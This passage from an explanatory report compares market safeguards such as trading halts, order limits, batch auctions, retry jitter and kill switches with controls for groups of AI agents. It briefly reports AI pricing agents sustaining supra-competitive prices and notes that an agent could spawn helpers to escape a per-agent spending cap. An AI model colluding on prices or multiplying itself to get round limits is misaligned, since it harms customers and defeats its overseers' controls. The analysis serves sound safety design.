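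When customers could compare all five shops instead of three, most shops failed with every model, even when they were instructed to keep prices above cost. A shop can charge more than cost and still lose money, because it buys stock before it knows how much it will sell.

Karten and colleagues compare this to the 2010 crash. The downward spiral is similar, but prices did not return to their earlier level. After most competitors had failed, the surviving Gemini shops charged 3.4 times cost on average.

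AI sellers can also fail in the opposite direction, by keeping prices too high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that agents could easily keep prices above the competitive level when they saw their rivals' exact price histories and chose a new price each time. Agents that received summaries and changed their pricing less often moved towards competitive prices. An alarm for sudden price moves would miss the overcharging because the prices look stable.

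Microsoft's simulation can't show whether agent marketplaces would crash, because its agents did not learn from earlier trades and the market did not change over time. Most of its failures were bad choices by individual agents. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The precedent would apply most directly if traders bought and sold contracts on computing power. In August, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026) reported that CME planned to list futures on the rental prices of two Nvidia chips. Regulators had not yet approved the plan, according to The Information's *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. Other exchanges were still seeking approval for similar contracts in mid-November, according to *Compute Desk raises $45m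 to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (Srinivasan, 2026).

Nobody can store an hour of computing, but traders can hold a futures contract on computing time, resell it, and put up only part of its value. Such contracts would have nearly all the features in the table, including forced sales. A crash in their price could disrupt computing, even with every server still running, if cloud companies tied their rental prices to the futures price or if many agents used it to decide when to run their work.

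## Which market safeguards would suit groups of AI agents?

Exchanges and network engineers have developed several kinds of safeguard, each for a different kind of failure, and most have a rough equivalent for AI agents.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Equivalent for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Trading pause | Prices fall faster than buyers can respond | Stop calling a failing service for a while |
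| Limit on each participant | One program runs out of control | Cap an agent's spending, requests and repeated actions |
| Batch auction | Traders race to be first | Collect requests or offers, then choose among them |
| Random waiting | Many retries arrive together | The same |
| Admission limit | Requests exceed capacity | The same |

### Trading pauses

US exchanges pause trading in two ways. One uses price bands, known as limit up-limit down, to pause a single share or fund for five minutes when its price moves too far from its recent average. Wang and Saxena simulated this kind of pause.

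A market-wide halt stops trading in all shares. According to MIT Sloan, trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. It stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%. US exchanges introduced the first version of this rule in 1988, after the October 1987 crash. The rule halted trading once before 2020, then four times within ten days at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

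During a pause, programs that react to each new price have nothing to react to, and slower buyers have time to notice that shares are cheap. The five-second pause in May 2010 probably helped in this way. But a pause also deprives investors of information, as happened on 24 August 2015.

US shares opened sharply lower that Monday after heavy selling in Asia, and the price bands set off pauses in hundreds of securities. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 pauses, all in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs* cites an estimate of more than 1,000 pauses in such funds, or about 85% of the day's total. The two figures are consistent if 1,278 is the total for funds and ordinary shares together, since 85% of it is 1,086. Each affected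 fund then paused more than three times on average, so one pause was often not enough to settle the price.

The pauses made the funds harder to price. Suppose a fund holds one share each of companies A and B. A is trading at $46, while B is paused and might reopen anywhere between $36 and $46, so the fund is worth between $82 and $92. A market maker that wants to be sure of not losing money will bid no more than $82, which is $10 too low if B reopens at $46. On the morning of the pauses, some funds did trade far below the value of their holdings.

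The ICI, the US fund industry's trade body, also blamed the fact that exchanges had no common procedure for reopening trading after a pause. The exchanges later agreed that other venues would wait for a share's main exchange to reopen trading in it.

China had a worse experience with its market-wide circuit breaker, which took effect in January 2016. The rule paused trading for 15 minutes if an index of large shares fell 5%, and closed the market for the day if the index fell 7%. The market hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when it closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the rule. The two limits were only two percentage points apart, compared with six for the first two US limits, so a little more selling after the first halt was enough to close the market for the day.

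### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

Many traders suspected that the Chinese rule itself had made people sell, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose an investor who needs cash today expects to lose 3% if a halt traps the shares overnight, but can sell now at a price 0.5% too low. Selling now makes sense once the chance of a halt exceeds 0.5/3, or about 17%. Each such sale moves the price closer to the limit, which raises the chance of a halt for everyone else.

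Hui Chen and three colleagues built a mathematical model in which this happens, then looked for signs of it in E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the price approached the level that triggers a market-wide halt, it swung more, further falls became more likely, and trading increased. These results fit the model, but bad news can both push the price near that level and cause all of these changes, so the data can't show how much the halt rule itself contributed.

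Some limits cap how far a single share's price can move in a day but leave the rest of the market open. Studies disagree about whether these limits calm trading as the price approaches them. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) cites evidence of a magnet effect, in which the price accelerates toward its limit, in Taiwan and Korea, but of the reverse in US Treasury bond futures. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that trading in China calmed before a share reached its limit, especially when the price was falling.

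*The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) reached the opposite conclusion because sell orders soared and bids vanished near the lower price limit on crash days. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because once a price reaches that limit, unfilled sell orders pile up whether or not anyone rushed to sell beforehand.

Chen recommends wider limits in markets where prices normally vary more, and argues against using the price alone as the trigger. He saw no obvious signs that the US market had stopped working properly before the halts of March 2020, so the halts might not have been necessary.

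Software engineers borrowed the name "circuit breaker" for a similar device. A program stops calling a service after, say, five failed requests in a row, waits 30 seconds, then sends one test request and resumes if it succeeds. This suits AI agents because it stops retries from adding to an overload. It can cause trouble if thousands of agents use identical settings, since they may all return at the same moment.

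A hard cutoff on a shared service could also have a magnet effect. An agent that sees that 95% of the day's shared quota has been used has good reason to submit all its remaining work at once. Slowing requests gradually as the quota runs down gives agents less reason to rush.

### Limits on each participant

Knight Capital's $460 million loss in 2012 is the standard example used to argue for checking orders before they reach an exchange. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, one of its eight servers lacked new code and turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made the problem worse.

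The SEC had adopted its Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It requires brokers to check orders automatically before sending them to an exchange, and to reject any that exceed a customer's credit limit, have an implausible price or size, or look like duplicates. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* lists these controls among recent improvements to US share trading. However, requiring limits helps only if they cover the part of the system that fails. The rule already applied to Knight, and the SEC fined the firm $12 million for breaking it.

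Since 2018, European trading firms have had to follow more detailed standards, known as RTS 6. They must cap the price, value and size of each order and the number of messages they send. They also need a kill switch, which cancels all their unfilled orders at once. Another control disables a trading program after it has carried out the same strategy a set number of times, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. With a limit of 100 trades per customer order, Knight's faulty server could have made at most 21,200 trades, about half a percent of the actual number.

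A limit that is too strict can interrupt legitimate trading, for example, after a firm has bought one stock but before it has sold another to offset the risk. Kill switches can also harm other traders. If 20 market makers set similar loss limits, one sharp fall could make all of them cancel their bids.

AI agents can have similar controls. In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, Hemingway (2026) tests a hard stop after a set number of steps, a spending limit, a pause until a person approves, and a loop detector. He puts the kill switch outside the agent so that stopping it does not depend on its own program. These small experiments by one engineer concern single agents more than groups.

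The limits should also apply to all of an owner's agents combined. Otherwise, an agent with a $100 limit could start 50 helpers, each with its own $100 limit, and spend another $5,000 through them.

Even well-designed limits on individual agents do not control their combined load. If a service can handle 5,000 requests a second and 1,000 agents may each send 10 a second, together they can send twice what it can handle without any agent breaking its limit. Individual limits suit failures like Knight's, but a large group of agents also needs a limit on the shared service.

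### Auctions instead of races

In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. All orders from a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, would trade at one price, regardless of which arrived first.

They wanted to end the races between fast firms described earlier. Suppose ten equally fast firms see the same news, and one of them is a market maker with an order at the old price. The other nine try to trade against that order, so the market maker loses the race nine times out of ten. It covers these losses by charging everyone a wider spread.

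With an auction, the market maker usually has time to cancel. A speed advantage matters only if the news arrives just before the interval ends:

fraction of news for which speed matters = speed advantage / length of interval

If a market holds an auction every 100 milliseconds, a firm that is one millisecond faster than its rivals can use that advantage only on news that arrives in the last millisecond, which is 1% of the interval. If several firms still try to trade against an outdated order, they must compete by offering a better price.

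Their evidence came from brief price gaps between the E-mini and the index fund SPY. As firms got faster, the typical gap shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but competition hardly reduced the profit from each trade. Aquilina and colleagues later estimated that such races cost about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide.

However, an auction gets the seller a better deal only if more buyers arrive before it takes place. In the thin order book from the first section, the seller of 550 shares sold the first 250 above 9.80 and the last 300 at 9.80. In an auction with the same bids, all 550 would sell at one price, at best 9.80. With bids for another 500 shares at 9.99, all 550 would sell at 9.99. A tenth of a second is long enough for other programs to place such bids, but the buyers who ended the 2010 crash took minutes to arrive.

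Critics also object that everyone has to wait, including investors who have no part in the races. A market maker doesn't know until the auction whether its order will trade, which makes it harder to offset its risk elsewhere. If one exchange holds auctions while others trade continuously, prices on the others can move between auctions, and traders may leave. In March 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange replaced auctions held every few seconds with continuous trading.

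Waiting is less of a problem for AI agents, since they already take seconds or minutes to decide. In Microsoft's simulated marketplace, where first offers won at least 60% of the time, a customer's agent could collect offers for ten seconds and then compare them. Businesses would then have little reason to pay for speed. A computing service could likewise collect jobs for a moment and then divide them among its servers.

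Batching can create a new kind of crowding. If the operator announces every result at once, agents may all respond at the same moment, as drivers did after the daily traffic broadcast.

### Random waits and refused requests

When 1,000 agents lose their connection to a service at the same time, a rule such as "try again after one second" makes them all retry at the same time. Suppose the service can accept 100 of them at a time. Doubling the wait after each failure, known as exponential backoff, lengthens the gaps between attempts, but the remaining agents still retry together. The service receives 1,000 requests after one second, 900 after three and 800 after seven.

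If each agent instead chooses a random first wait of up to 20 seconds, the service receives about 50 requests a second, usually between 36 and 64, and can accept them all.

Random waits work because they give identical agents different inputs, as the random numbers did in the server experiment. Ethernet, the standard for wired local networks, has long used this to separate devices that try to send at once. After a collision, each device chooses randomly between two time slots, then among four after another collision, then among eight. The chance that two devices collide all three times is

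1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64

In a simulation that Brooker published in 2015, random waits cut the number of requests by more than half when 100 clients competed.

The software around an AI agent should choose the agent's random wait, because some language models ignored the random numbers in their prompts. Staggering the agents' decisions in the simulated share market and warning only some of the drivers had a similar effect to random waits. However, an urgent job may draw a long wait.

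Since random waits don't reduce demand, an overloaded service also has to limit retries or refuse work. In a 2016 book on running large services, Google engineers describe a retry budget, which lets each client send retries for at most about 10% of its requests. In the earlier example of a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second, two retries per request limited the safe load to 333. With the budget, total requests can be at most 1.1 times the original number, so

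safe load = 1,000 / 1.1 ≈ 909 requests a second

An admission limit caps how much work a service accepts, and load shedding means immediately refusing the rest. The dispute over GitHub's outages was partly about which requests to refuse first. If urgent work gets priority, agents have a reason to label all their work urgent. A service could give each owner a fixed number of urgent requests a day, so that using one on a trivial job leaves fewer for urgent work.

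Agents that one service refuses may also overload another. Suppose three cloud companies can each handle 1,000 requests a second and each receives 800. If one fails and its customers' agents split evenly between the other two, each of those receives 1,200 and has to refuse some requests too, although it was working normally.

### Could there be a circuit breaker for AI trading?

In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She posed this as a research question, along with whether designers could build public policy aims into agents' objectives. In the same speech, she said that relying on a person for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic".

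Arithmetic supports her doubt. A person who spends 30 seconds on each decision can check 960 actions in an eight-hour day, but a single agent that acts once a minute takes 1,440 actions a day. The reviewer would also have good reason to stop reading carefully, like the Citigroup trader faced with 711 warnings. People can still set limits in advance, approve a few irreversible actions, and decide when to restart a system after a halt.

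Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, described the speech as a possible change of course after years of the Bank saying existing rules were enough. Members of Parliament had criticized a "wait-and-see approach" in January (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*). By late September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for a kill switch before new regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

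Industry advisers had already warned in February that agents may act too quickly for people to use kill switches and circuit breakers in time, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). Some members feared that a switch meant to stop one system could also block payments across the financial system. Others asked whether AI trading posed any danger that earlier trading algorithms did not. These were the members' own views, not the Bank's policy.

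Regulators would have to choose between stopping all trading and stopping only trading by AI agents. Freezing only the agents' orders worked better in Wang and Saxena's simulation, but an exchange can't do this unless agents' orders are reliably labeled. A freeze would also have to leave AI market makers' bids in place, or it would remove buyers from a falling market.

### What stopping costs, and who could order it

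A stock exchange can close for 15 minutes because few people need to sell a share right then, but payments, hospital systems and power grids cannot simply stop. Even where a halt is acceptable, the cost of false alarms accumulates. If each halt costs $1 million and a real emergency would cost $50 million, halts are worthwhile only if more than one in 50 prevents an emergency.

Hemingway recommends that controls "fail closed", meaning that an agent stops if it can't confirm that it still has permission. That is sensible for an agent that buys office supplies but dangerous for one that dispatches ambulances. Stopping halfway through a task can also do damage, for example when an agent has taken money from one account but not yet paid it into another.

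An operator can often refuse new tasks while agents finish their current ones, or hand essential work to a simpler program with fixed rules. The operator should also restart agents at random times over several minutes, because restarting them all at once could cause a second overload, like the backlog that followed the database fault at AWS.

US exchanges can halt together because they follow the same index and rules, but agents spread across many companies have no shared index or rules. A company that sells access to an AI model could cut off every agent using it, but this would also stop harmless and essential work, and it would not affect models that people run on their own computers.

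The operator of a shared resource is usually in the best position to act first, because it can see the total load and refuse requests without knowing who built the agents. Business Quarter reports that some financial institutions have already restricted outside automated access to customers' accounts. When a halt in one place would push agents elsewhere, the operators need to agree beforehand on who may order a wider halt, what triggers it, and how work resumes, because they would have little time to negotiate during an emergency.

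### Records for an investigation

Business Quarter adds that financial firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Investigating a failure among many agents would require more information than this.

| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Who was responsible for an action? | The owner, the agent, any agent that started it, and its permissions |
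| Did agents react to each other or to the same news? | What each agent read, and when |
| Did demand rise or capacity disappear? | Refusals, retries, cancellations and withdrawn capacity, as well as completed actions |
| Why did separate agents make the same choice? | The model, its version and its instructions |
| Did a halt help? | The time of every stop and restart |

The audit trail of May 2010 identified traders but left out their cancelled orders. US regulators have since required a consolidated audit trail, which records new, changed and cancelled orders across exchanges and links them to customers. A similar record for agents would be more intrusive, because the text an agent reads may include its owner's emails or medical details. Companies could keep that text themselves, protect it against alteration, and release it only for an investigation.

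The companies' clocks would also have to agree. If two companies' clocks differ by a second and one agent responds to another within a tenth of a second, the combined records may show the response before the action that prompted it. European rules require high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of official time. Most AI agents are slow enough for a looser standard, but the programs they start may need a stricter one.
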